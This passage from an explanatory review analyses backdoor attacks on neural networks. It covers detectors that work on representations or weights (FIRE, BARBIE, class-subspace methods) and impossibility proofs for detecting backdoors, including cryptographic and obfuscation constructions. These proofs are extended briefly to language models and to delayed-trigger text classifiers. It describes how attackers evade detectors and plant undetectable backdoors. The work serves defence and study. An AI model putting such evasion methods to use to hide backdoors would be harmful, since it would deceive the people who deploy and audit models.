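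Their detector checks for triggered inputs while the model is in use. When the network labels an image "bird", the detector measures how similar the image's representation is to the average for clean bird images at each of the three layers, then adds up the three similarity scores. It flags the image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average total for clean bird images.

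Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the new detector caught an average of 98.1% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, it caught essentially all of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Activation clustering caught only 24.7% on GTSRB and SCAn caught 45.6%, which suggests that the last hidden layer was a poor place to look for the trace in those networks. None of the six attacks was designed to evade the new detector.

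Measurements from other networks suggest that the trace is clearest in the last layers instead. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* measures how similar clean images of the target class are to one another, and how similar triggered images from other classes are to those clean images, using the features that matter most for recognising the target class. In seven of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the difference between these two similarities was largest at the last of the four layers measured. For a one-pixel trigger, the difference grew from 0.02 at the 5th layer to 0.44 at the 17th. For an all-to-one version of WaNet, it was at most 0.05 up to the 13th layer, then 0.28 at the 17th.

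These figures are averages and don't account for how much individual images vary, so a wider gap isn't always easier to detect. But they show that in some networks the critical layer isn't an early one.

*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) found that the best layer also depends on the attack. Its method relies on a separate detector to flag triggered inputs, then tries to recover the correct label by removing the trigger's effect from the representation.

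They first tested this with known triggers. At five points in each network, they averaged the difference in representations between 100 images with the trigger and the same images without it. They then subtracted this average from the representations of triggered images and ran the rest of the network. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that regained their correct label in one of the networks.

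| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint picture over the image | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 91.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Different trigger for each image | 91.3% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

The faint picture was easiest to remove at the start of the network, while warping could not be removed until the middle. When every image had its own trigger, the effect was not consistent enough to subtract until the end. The best place to subtract each attack's effect was similar across datasets and networks. In 10 of the 21 combinations tested, subtracting there brought accuracy to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

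The last column also shows that triggered images did not merge completely with the target class in these three attacks, because the network retained information about their original classes. Subtracting the same vector from all of them gave an accuracy of at least 50% in every row. If no such information remained, accuracy would have been about 11%, the rate expected from guessing among nine classes. In a fourth attack, where the attacker also controls training, accuracy at the last point was only 4.3%. The images may have merged with the target class, or the trigger may just have moved different images in different directions.

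A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to estimate its effect from flagged inputs as they arrive. Ahlers and colleagues compare these inputs with 100 clean images and with blurred and recoloured copies of the inputs themselves, because blurring and recolouring tend to disrupt a trigger more than the image's real content. By the tenth triggered input, the method gave the correct label between 42% and 89% of the time. In all 21 combinations, it did better than an existing method that cleans the input with an image generator, and it took less than 30 milliseconds per image instead of about 1.4 seconds.

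These tests used seven existing attacks. Ahlers and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on a backdoor that needs several different shifts to undo, which an attacker could try to build.

### Measuring how strongly one label overrides another

Someone who has only a finished model has no poisoned examples to inspect and may never see a triggered input. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe a method called BARBIE for finding backdoored models in this situation. They argue that representations still differ in these models, but that attackers can easily defeat measures based on clusters or distances. BARBIE instead measures how easily one representation overrides another.

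Take a representation *z*ᵢ that the network labels *i* and another, *z*ⱼ, that it labels *j*. Mix them in varying proportions:

(1 − α)*z*ᵢ + α*z*ⱼ.

The relative competition score from *i* to *j* is the smallest amount α of *z*ⱼ that makes the rest of the network switch to label *j*. A representation dominated by a trigger should override others unusually easily, so scores from other labels to its label should be low.

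The two-dimensional example shows how this differs from looking for separate groups. The boundary lies halfway between the source mean at (−4, 0) and the clean target mean at (4, 0), so the score from source to target is 0.5. Poison at (12, 0) would score 0.25, because its signal is much stronger than necessary. Poison at (4, 8) would score 0.5, like a clean example, even though a filter would find it easily. Poison at (4, 0) would also score 0.5, and a filter would miss it too. In a real network, layers after the representation may make the boundary curved, so the score might reveal other differences.

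BARBIE doesn't need any images, clean or triggered, because it constructs representations by optimisation and feeds them into the later part of the network. For each label, it builds one set meant to resemble ordinary representations and another that raises that label's output while lowering the outputs of all other labels. The second set is meant to exaggerate any abnormality a backdoor has added. BARBIE then calculates scores between labels and checks them for unusual values, averages and distributions.

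Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models, using four image datasets and 14 types of attack. Its average detection rate was higher than that of seven earlier detectors, by 17% for attacks that work on images from any class, 28% for those that work on chosen classes, 43% for those with a different trigger for each image and 11% for clean-label attacks. It also gave fewer false alarms. These figures are relative to other detectors, so they don't show what share of backdoored models BARBIE misses or how often it flags a clean one.

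Zhang and colleagues report that BARBIE withstands two attacks in which the attacker controls training and tries to disguise the representations. One makes triggered and clean representations similar, and the other makes the triggered ones more varied. But both attacks target the relation between representations, not the competition score. A model trained to keep its scores within the normal range would be a harder test.

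### Looking for a trace in the weights

The class-subspace method also looks for backdoored models, and starts from the idea that poisoned examples leave a residue in the weights. In some linear classifiers, the weights for a class are a sum of the training examples with that label, each multiplied by a number that is never negative. For an unpoisoned class *k* with clean examples *y*ᵢ,

*w*ₖ = Σ γᵢ*y*ᵢ.

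For the target class *t*, the sum also includes a poisoned example *b*:

*w*ₜ = Σ γᵢ*y*ᵢ + α*b*, with α greater than zero.

Suppose the defender looks for the unit vector that scores highest for a class among those perpendicular to all of that class's clean examples. For an unpoisoned class, the highest score is zero, because the class's weights are a combination of those examples. For the target class, the highest score is the length of the part of α*b* that is perpendicular to the clean examples. The target class therefore stands out even if other classes have much stronger ordinary features.

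This method works only if the poisoned example contains something that no combination of clean examples can reproduce. In a representation of 512 numbers, combinations of several thousand clean images would normally cover the whole space. No direction would then be perpendicular to all of them, and the method could not distinguish the target class. It would also fail if the trigger were made entirely from the target class's own features.

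In practice, the researchers penalise resemblance to the features each class depends on, rather than forbidding it, and they estimate those features from ten clean images per class. They can add this penalty to existing detectors. For each class, one such detector searches for an artificial image that gives that class the largest possible lead over the runner-up. It raises an alarm if one class's lead is unusually large.

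The table shows how often this detector correctly identified both the backdoored model and its target class, with and without the penalty. The researchers used CIFAR-10 for all but the last row. For the first five attacks, they chose the lowest poison rate at which the backdoor worked well. For the patch attacks, this was 0.1% of the training set, or 50 mislabelled images.

| Attack | Original detector | With the penalty |
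|---|---|---|
| Patch, any source class | 82% | 92% |
| Clean-label | 30% | 76% |
| Reduced range of colours | 0% | 36% |
| Patch, one source class | 66% | 96% |
| Same, plus 50 correctly labelled triggered images | 40% | 70% |
| Tan and Shokri's attack | 0% | 40% |
| DRUPE, which disperses poison among clean data | 4% | 60% |

The penalty also reduced false alarms on clean models, from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 14% on GTSRB.

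Qi and colleagues' adaptive blended attack provides some of the best support for the fallback claim. Robust whitening removed only 6.9% of its poison from the training data, but the class-subspace method identified the backdoored models in 98% of trials. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack succeeded 91% of the time in these models and 76.5% in Qi and colleagues' main experiment. Still, the results suggest that a backdoor can escape filters on the training data and be easy to detect by examining the model.

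An attacker who only supplies data can also make the model harder to identify as backdoored. For the patch attack on one source class, the researchers kept the 50 mislabelled images and added 150 correctly labelled images with the trigger. Detection fell from 96% to 46%, while attack success fell only from 92% to 89%. Detection also varied with the network design. With 50 correctly labelled images, it was 70% for the main network but only 20% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

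The researchers also designed an attack against their own method. They targeted the class "dog" and made the trigger from pieces of a dog's face, so that it would share the features the penalty suppresses. In the strongest version, triggered images were almost as similar to clean dog images on those features (0.64) as clean dog images were to one another (0.67). The method still identified the model in 90% of trials. But this attacker supplied only data and could not train the network to evade the detector.

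Tan and Shokri's attacker does control training, but the increase from 0% to 40% shows that at least some of the ten models still contained a trace. The missed 60% is harder to interpret because some of those models may have contained nothing this method could find, or the search may have failed to find what was there.

The researchers ran the search five times on each model with different random starting points, so 40% is 20 successes in 50 trials. If each backdoored model had an independent 40% chance of being caught in each run, five runs would catch 92% of them, but would also flag about 18% of clean models. If the method always caught the same four models and missed the other six, repeating the search would not help.

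A negative result from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. If a defender thinks a model has a 10% chance of containing this kind of backdoor, a negative result lowers that estimate only to about 6.5%.

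## What do the impossibility proofs establish?

Experiments can show that some defenses miss some backdoors, while a proof can cover every defense of a given kind, including those nobody has invented yet. But each proof in this area applies to a game with fixed rules about what the attacker may change, what the defender sees and which errors count. Some of the best-known results concern finished models and leave open whether triggered and clean inputs get different representations.

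### Detection as a statistical test

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use a coin toss to decide whether a training set is clean or poisoned. Every example in a clean set comes from the clean distribution, while each example in a poisoned set has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker's distribution instead. The detector must decide whether the set is clean or poisoned, so an error rate of one half is no better than guessing.

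They compare four detectors:

| Detector | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Model only | The trained model and some clean examples |
| Training set | The training set and some clean examples |
| Clean distribution | The training set and the exact clean distribution |
| Fully informed | The training set and the exact distributions of clean and poisoned examples |

Each detector can do at least as well as the one above it, because it could compute that detector's input from its own. A proof that one detector must fail therefore applies to those above it. Robust whitening and the other filters count as training-set detectors because they compute their representations from the training data.

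Pichler and colleagues use total variation distance to measure how much the clean and poisoned distributions differ. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a sample is equally likely to come from either, the best possible test has an error rate of (1 − distance)/2. Two bell curves 4 standard deviations apart have a distance of about 0.954, which gives the 2.3% error rate of the halfway cutoff in the earlier bird example.

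The theorem allows only attacks in which the two distributions are at least 1 − β apart, where β can be tiny. This should favour the detector. But if there are infinitely many possible examples and any overlap is allowed, no detector can guarantee an error rate below one half unless it knows the attacker's distribution. For each such detector, some combination of clean data and poison reduces it to guessing. If there are only *K* possible examples, a guaranteed error rate of α requires a training set of at least roughly

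√(β*K* ln(1/(2α))).

For CIFAR-10, with β = 0.001 and α = 10%, that is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ images. The real training set has 50,000.

A hypothetical example shows how distributions that barely overlap can still be hard to tell apart. Suppose there are a trillion possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws all the poison from that list. The distance between the clean and poison distributions is 0.999. In a training set of 5,000 examples with 5% poison, about 255 would be on the list, compared with about 5 in a clean set. Someone with the list could spot the attack immediately, but without it the 5,000 examples would look like any other random draw from the trillion, almost certainly with no repeats.

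Khaddaj and colleagues said detection is difficult because we lack a good description of natural images. In this proof, the detector has a perfect description of the clean data and still fails. But the clean data in the proof can be chosen to suit the attacker. The count for CIFAR-10 includes every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static, whereas real photographs have a lot of structure that a detector can use.

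The game also doesn't require the poison to create a working backdoor. A network could learn nothing from the attacker's list in the invented case, because the examples on it share no pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't test Tran and colleagues' argument for a trace, which applies only when the network learns the trigger.

Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a backdoor that works. Their detector multiplies each two-dimensional data point by its label, 1 or −1, projects the result onto one direction and checks whether the projections follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the direction can flip labels and move points without changing the distribution of the projections. With about half of 150 examples poisoned, the check gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise suspicion, even though the poison had changed the classifier's decision boundary.

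However, an attack that defeats one detector may be easy to catch with another. Based on the numbers in the example, the two groups lie about seven standard deviations apart at right angles to the direction the detector uses, so a spectral filter would find the poisoned points.

The paper also proves that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough, but the guarantee is weak. With only ten possible examples, a poison rate of 5% and nearly separate distributions, about 106,000 training examples are needed to guarantee an error rate of 10%.

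Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data, and they acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios. This is a reasonable reading of their theorem, but it doesn't settle whether assuming that the network can learn the trigger is enough for detection.

### Why equal entropy is not enough

A claim that poisoned data is hard to detect depends on how its author measures similarity. Total variation distance is a demanding measure because it limits the success of every possible test. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is, gives no such limit. For outcomes with probabilities *p*ᵢ, it is

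*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose one machine prints 1 or 2 with equal probability, and another prints 3 or 4 with equal probability. Both distributions have an entropy of 1 bit, but they have no outcome in common, so a single printed number identifies the machine.

The same thing can happen with representations, because the entropy of a bell curve depends on its spread and not on its centre. In the two-dimensional example, poison centred at (4, 8) with the same scatter as the clean target examples at (4, 0) would have the same entropy, even though the groups are eight standard deviations apart. An entropy gap of zero therefore does not show whether a filter could find the poison.

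The entropy of a classifier's outputs doesn't guarantee that a backdoor can be detected either. A network that gives an image a 95% probability of being an airplane and a 5% probability of being a bird has the same output entropy as one that reverses the two numbers. A backdoor could therefore change the label every time without changing the entropy.

Some defenses look for unusual output entropy. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that these defenses fail if the backdoor doesn't act as soon as the trigger appears. They built text classifiers that behave normally until the trigger has appeared a set number of times, so tests that only query the model may find nothing before then. But the attacker has to add a component that counts the triggers, and someone inspecting the model's internals might find it without measuring any output. Evading one kind of measurement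 is much easier than making a backdoored model indistinguishable from a clean one.

### When can a defender learn what is normal?

Pichler and colleagues' impossibility result depends on the attacker's distribution being unknown. They also prove that this doesn't matter when out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data that doesn't come from the usual source, is learnable. It is learnable if an algorithm that uses only clean data can, with enough of it, get as close as desired to the performance of the best possible test, at a rate that holds for every allowed attack.

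The theorem fixes the poison rate, training-set size and family of attacks. It shows that a detector with the training set and enough clean examples can come within any chosen margin of the fully informed detector's error rate if and only if out-of-distribution detection is learnable when each item to be judged is a whole training set. When this condition holds, knowing the attacker's distribution gives almost no advantage. The theorem doesn't establish whether photographs and realistic triggers satisfy the condition.

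Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study attacks that add a trigger to training examples and mislabel them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, filtering out these examples and learning a classifier that resists the trigger are nearly equivalent problems. A defender who can filter the data can then train on what remains. Conversely, a classifier that ignores the trigger will disagree with the false labels, and the defender can use those disagreements to identify the poisoned examples.

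This equivalence makes filtering seem as hard as robust learning, but it doesn't require the filter to use representations. It also depends on the labels being wrong, but in the attack that pastes hats onto cats, a classifier that ignored the hats would agree with every label.

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The trigger is a random input, and the attacker changes a function's output on that input while leaving its behaviour the same almost everywhere else. If the defender has unlimited computing power, whether they can defend a class of functions depends essentially on its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With limited computing power, the defender can efficiently defend any class they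 can efficiently learn.

The defender can train a replacement by labelling ordinary inputs with the suspect function and training a new function on those labels. They then compare the two functions on each new input. Suppose the attacker has changed the output for one input in a million. A sample of 5,000 inputs has only a 0.5% chance of including a changed label, so the replacement almost certainly learns the original behaviour. If the replacement is wrong on 1% of inputs, it will still give the original answer on a randomly chosen trigger about 99% of the time, and its disagreement with the suspect function will reveal the backdoor.

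This defense compares outputs, so it could work even if the trigger left no trace in the representations. But its guarantee requires a random trigger, and real attackers choose theirs. The converse also fails, since polynomial-size decision trees are easier to defend than to learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which includes programs whose workings are hidden.

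### Undetectable backdoors from cryptography

Cryptographic proofs concern backdoors that would take an infeasible amount of computation to find, even if the model contains the information a defender needs. This differs from the invented case with a trillion examples, where the defender lacks the information needed to find the poison.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define undetectability by comparing two training procedures, an honest one and one that plants a backdoor. Let *h* be a model from the honest procedure and *h̃* one from the attacker's. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if every efficient test *A*, given the complete description of a model, satisfies

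|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter *n*. A negligible amount shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n*. Under the weaker notion, black-box undetectability, the test can only query the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in a model from any training procedure, if secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and, if so, gives the attacker's chosen answer. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which this model differs from the original. Someone who reads the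 model's weights might notice the signature check, so this construction isn't white-box undetectable.

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, called random Fourier features. These models have one hidden layer of cosine functions with random weights, and only the last layer is trained. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. Telling this distribution from the prescribed one would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems to protect data against quantum computers.

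The theorem also assumes that inputs don't lie too close to the decision boundary. Within these limits, even someone with all the weights and all the training data can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. The training data doesn't help because the attacker never changed it.

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Neither result covers a deep network in which training adjusts every layer. The researchers suggest that a customer could block the attack on random features, without having to detect a backdoor, by supplying the randomness and checking that the provider used it.

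### Networks that hide their own workings

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, if the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or private training data.

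The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The security of proposed obfuscation methods rests on unproved assumptions, as security does throughout cryptography. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They extend the method to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text.

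The honest model in this theorem is also obfuscated. A customer could therefore recognise and refuse an obfuscated network without knowing whether it contained a backdoor. The theorem shows that anyone who accepts obfuscated networks can't rely on inspection to find the ones with backdoors. It doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier whose weights the developer hasn't changed after training.

Kalavasis and colleagues doubt that a white-box result could cover arbitrary training without an extra step of this kind. Honest training normally leaves structure in the weights, and a backdoored model would have to reproduce whatever structure an efficient test could check.

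### A reference model with added noise

Two papers from May 2026 aim to bring the cryptographic results closer to networks people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a proof for pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker edits the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

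The proof rests on sparse PCA, the problem of determining whether a cloud of points has extra variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Spectral filters look for this kind of signal in training examples, but here the points are columns of a weight matrix. The signal is hard to find when there are few columns. With 22 columns of 512 numbers each and equal variance in every other direction, the top eigenvector becomes informative only if the extra variance exceeds about 4.8 times the ordinary variance. Researchers believe that no efficient method can find a sufficiently weak signal of this kind.

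Sparse PCA concerns random points, but a pretrained network has one particular set of weights, so Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to some of the weights. Their clean reference is the original network with this noise, and their backdoored model is the original network with the same kind of noise and a hidden signal. They prove that any efficient test that distinguishes the two with a constant advantage would also solve sparse PCA. A test's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of reference models it flags.

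They argue that using a noisy network as the clean reference doesn't weaken the result. If the noise leaves the network's predictions unchanged, the noisy network is clean, and a detector that flags it is wrong. A detector that catches the backdoored models must then flag clean models almost as often.

But a defender may not mind that mistake. Suppose honest developers never add such noise and a website's scanner can recognise it. The scanner could reject every noisy model, including the backdoored ones, without causing false alarms among ordinary uploads. It would be a bad backdoor detector by Choudhary and colleagues' definition, but it would protect users. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a scanner, because it never compares the backdoored model with an ordinary trained network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the other May paper, makes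 a similar criticism and points out that the noisy weights don't follow a naturally occurring distribution.

The claim that noise leaves the predictions unchanged also has limits. The proof covers inputs for which the original network scores one label clearly above the others. It assumes that nearly all ordinary inputs are like this, but that assumption doesn't directly cover inputs with a trigger. In the experiments, the noisy and original networks gave the same prediction on 97.17% to 99.97% of test inputs, and the trigger worked about equally often on both, so the claim seems roughly right in practice.

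The accuracy figures are a bigger problem. The table shows averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations.

| Network | Accuracy, noisy reference | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.0 ± 0.5% | 74.1 ± 6.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8 ± 0.6% | 78.3 ± 4.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer | 97.5 ± 0.2% | 97.3 ± 0.1% | 99.6% |

The theorem's rules give the defender access to the data distribution, so the defender can measure a model's accuracy on test images. If the ResNet-18 accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff of 85% would pass nearly every reference model and reject about 94% of the backdoored ones. That is an advantage of about 0.94, whereas the theorem implies almost none. The three published detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested averaged an advantage of 0.12 across all their networks and datasets,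 so an accuracy test would have done far better in this case.

The theorem could still be correct, because it describes what happens as the layers become infinitely wide. The advantage must approach zero in that limit, but the proof doesn't establish how quickly, so it gives no figure for a network of any particular size. The ResNet-18 results suggest that the guarantee doesn't apply to this network, either because it is too small or because its settings are too far from the theorem's assumptions. Accuracy would be a much weaker clue for the vision transformer.

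Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of negligible advantage. It allows a defender an advantage that shrinks as slowly as 1/log *n*, which the defender could turn into a reliable test by examining about (log *n*)² independent models from the same source. With a negligible advantage, no feasible number of models would be enough.

### A conjecture about trained weights

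Eggen and colleagues compare the backdoored network with one that training might really have produced, rather than with the artificial reference. Nobody has a mathematical description of the weights of trained networks, so they can only conjecture, not prove, that no practical test can tell the two kinds of model apart. They also note that the ReLU result of Goldwasser and colleagues has the weaker, non-negligible kind of guarantee.

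The attack by Eggen and colleagues strengthens a direction that already separates the source class from the target class in the representation space. This makes the change look more natural, but part of the cryptographic argument no longer applies. The original proofs assume that the attacker chooses a random secret direction, whereas a defender can estimate this one by comparing the two classes. Eggen and colleagues concede this weakness but argue that the extra variance would still be hard to distinguish from what training produces.

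The threat model also assumes that the customer has no clean version of the network and can't train one. A defender with several clean networks could measure how much the weights usually vary in the suspect direction. The conjecture therefore depends on both the difficulty of a computation and the customer's lack of information, which a customer with more resources could obtain.

In the experiments, Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs likely triggers from a finished model, missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and classes. But many of the triggers already worked on clean networks. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger turned automobiles into trucks 91% of the time before the attacker changed any weights and 95% of the time afterwards. For ships and trucks on a ResNet-18, the rate rose from 33% to 93%, while overall accuracy fell from 94%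 to 91%. The second case is much better evidence of a hidden backdoor, because in the first the change to the weights had hardly any effect and so left little for a detector to find.

### Triggered inputs can still stand out

A backdoored model may be indistinguishable from a clean one and still represent triggered inputs very differently. In the cryptographic games, the defender must judge the model without knowing the trigger. The task is much easier for someone who has a collection of inputs they know are triggered.

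The random-feature construction is the clearest example. The trigger reverses the sign of nearly every hidden feature, so a representation *z* becomes approximately −*z* and the last layer outputs the opposite label. This moves the representation by about twice its length, far more than is necessary to change the label.

The triggered representations should also be separate from those of ordinary inputs, including inputs that already have the target label. In this kind of model, the dot product of two clean representations approximates a similarity measure that is always positive. Reversing the sign makes a triggered representation's dot products with clean ones negative. If the clean inputs are similar enough for these values to exceed the random error in size, a flat boundary can divide the two groups. This doesn't contradict the proof of undetectability, which concerns what a defender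 can learn from the model before seeing a triggered input.

The signature construction contains an even plainer trace. Part of the network checks whether the input carries a valid signature, and the result of that check separates triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly for practical purposes. A defender who can only query the model will never see this result, but one who can read the model could run the same public check on every input.

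Choudhary and colleagues prove that their backdoor shifts the model's representations. The trigger moves an image's representation along a hidden direction, and each edited layer passes the shift to the next. Clean images have almost no component in that direction. With enough pairs of triggered and clean images, someone could estimate the direction by averaging the differences between their representations, even though finding it from the weights alone may be infeasible.

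These examples don't prove that every backdoor must separate the groups at every layer. An attacker who builds the whole network could, in principle, make it recognise the trigger early and then replace the airplane's representation with one from a large stock of genuine birds. Nothing unusual would appear in later layers, although the earlier recognition step would still separate the groups. So, under their assumptions, the proofs rule out a universal test for backdoors in finished models, but they don't construct a backdoor that leaves no difference anywhere in the network.

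The impossibility proofs also establish nothing definite about attackers who can only poison data. In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, rewrites the network or edits its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone could meet their definition of an undetectable backdoor, and cite Tran and colleagues' spectral filter as evidence.
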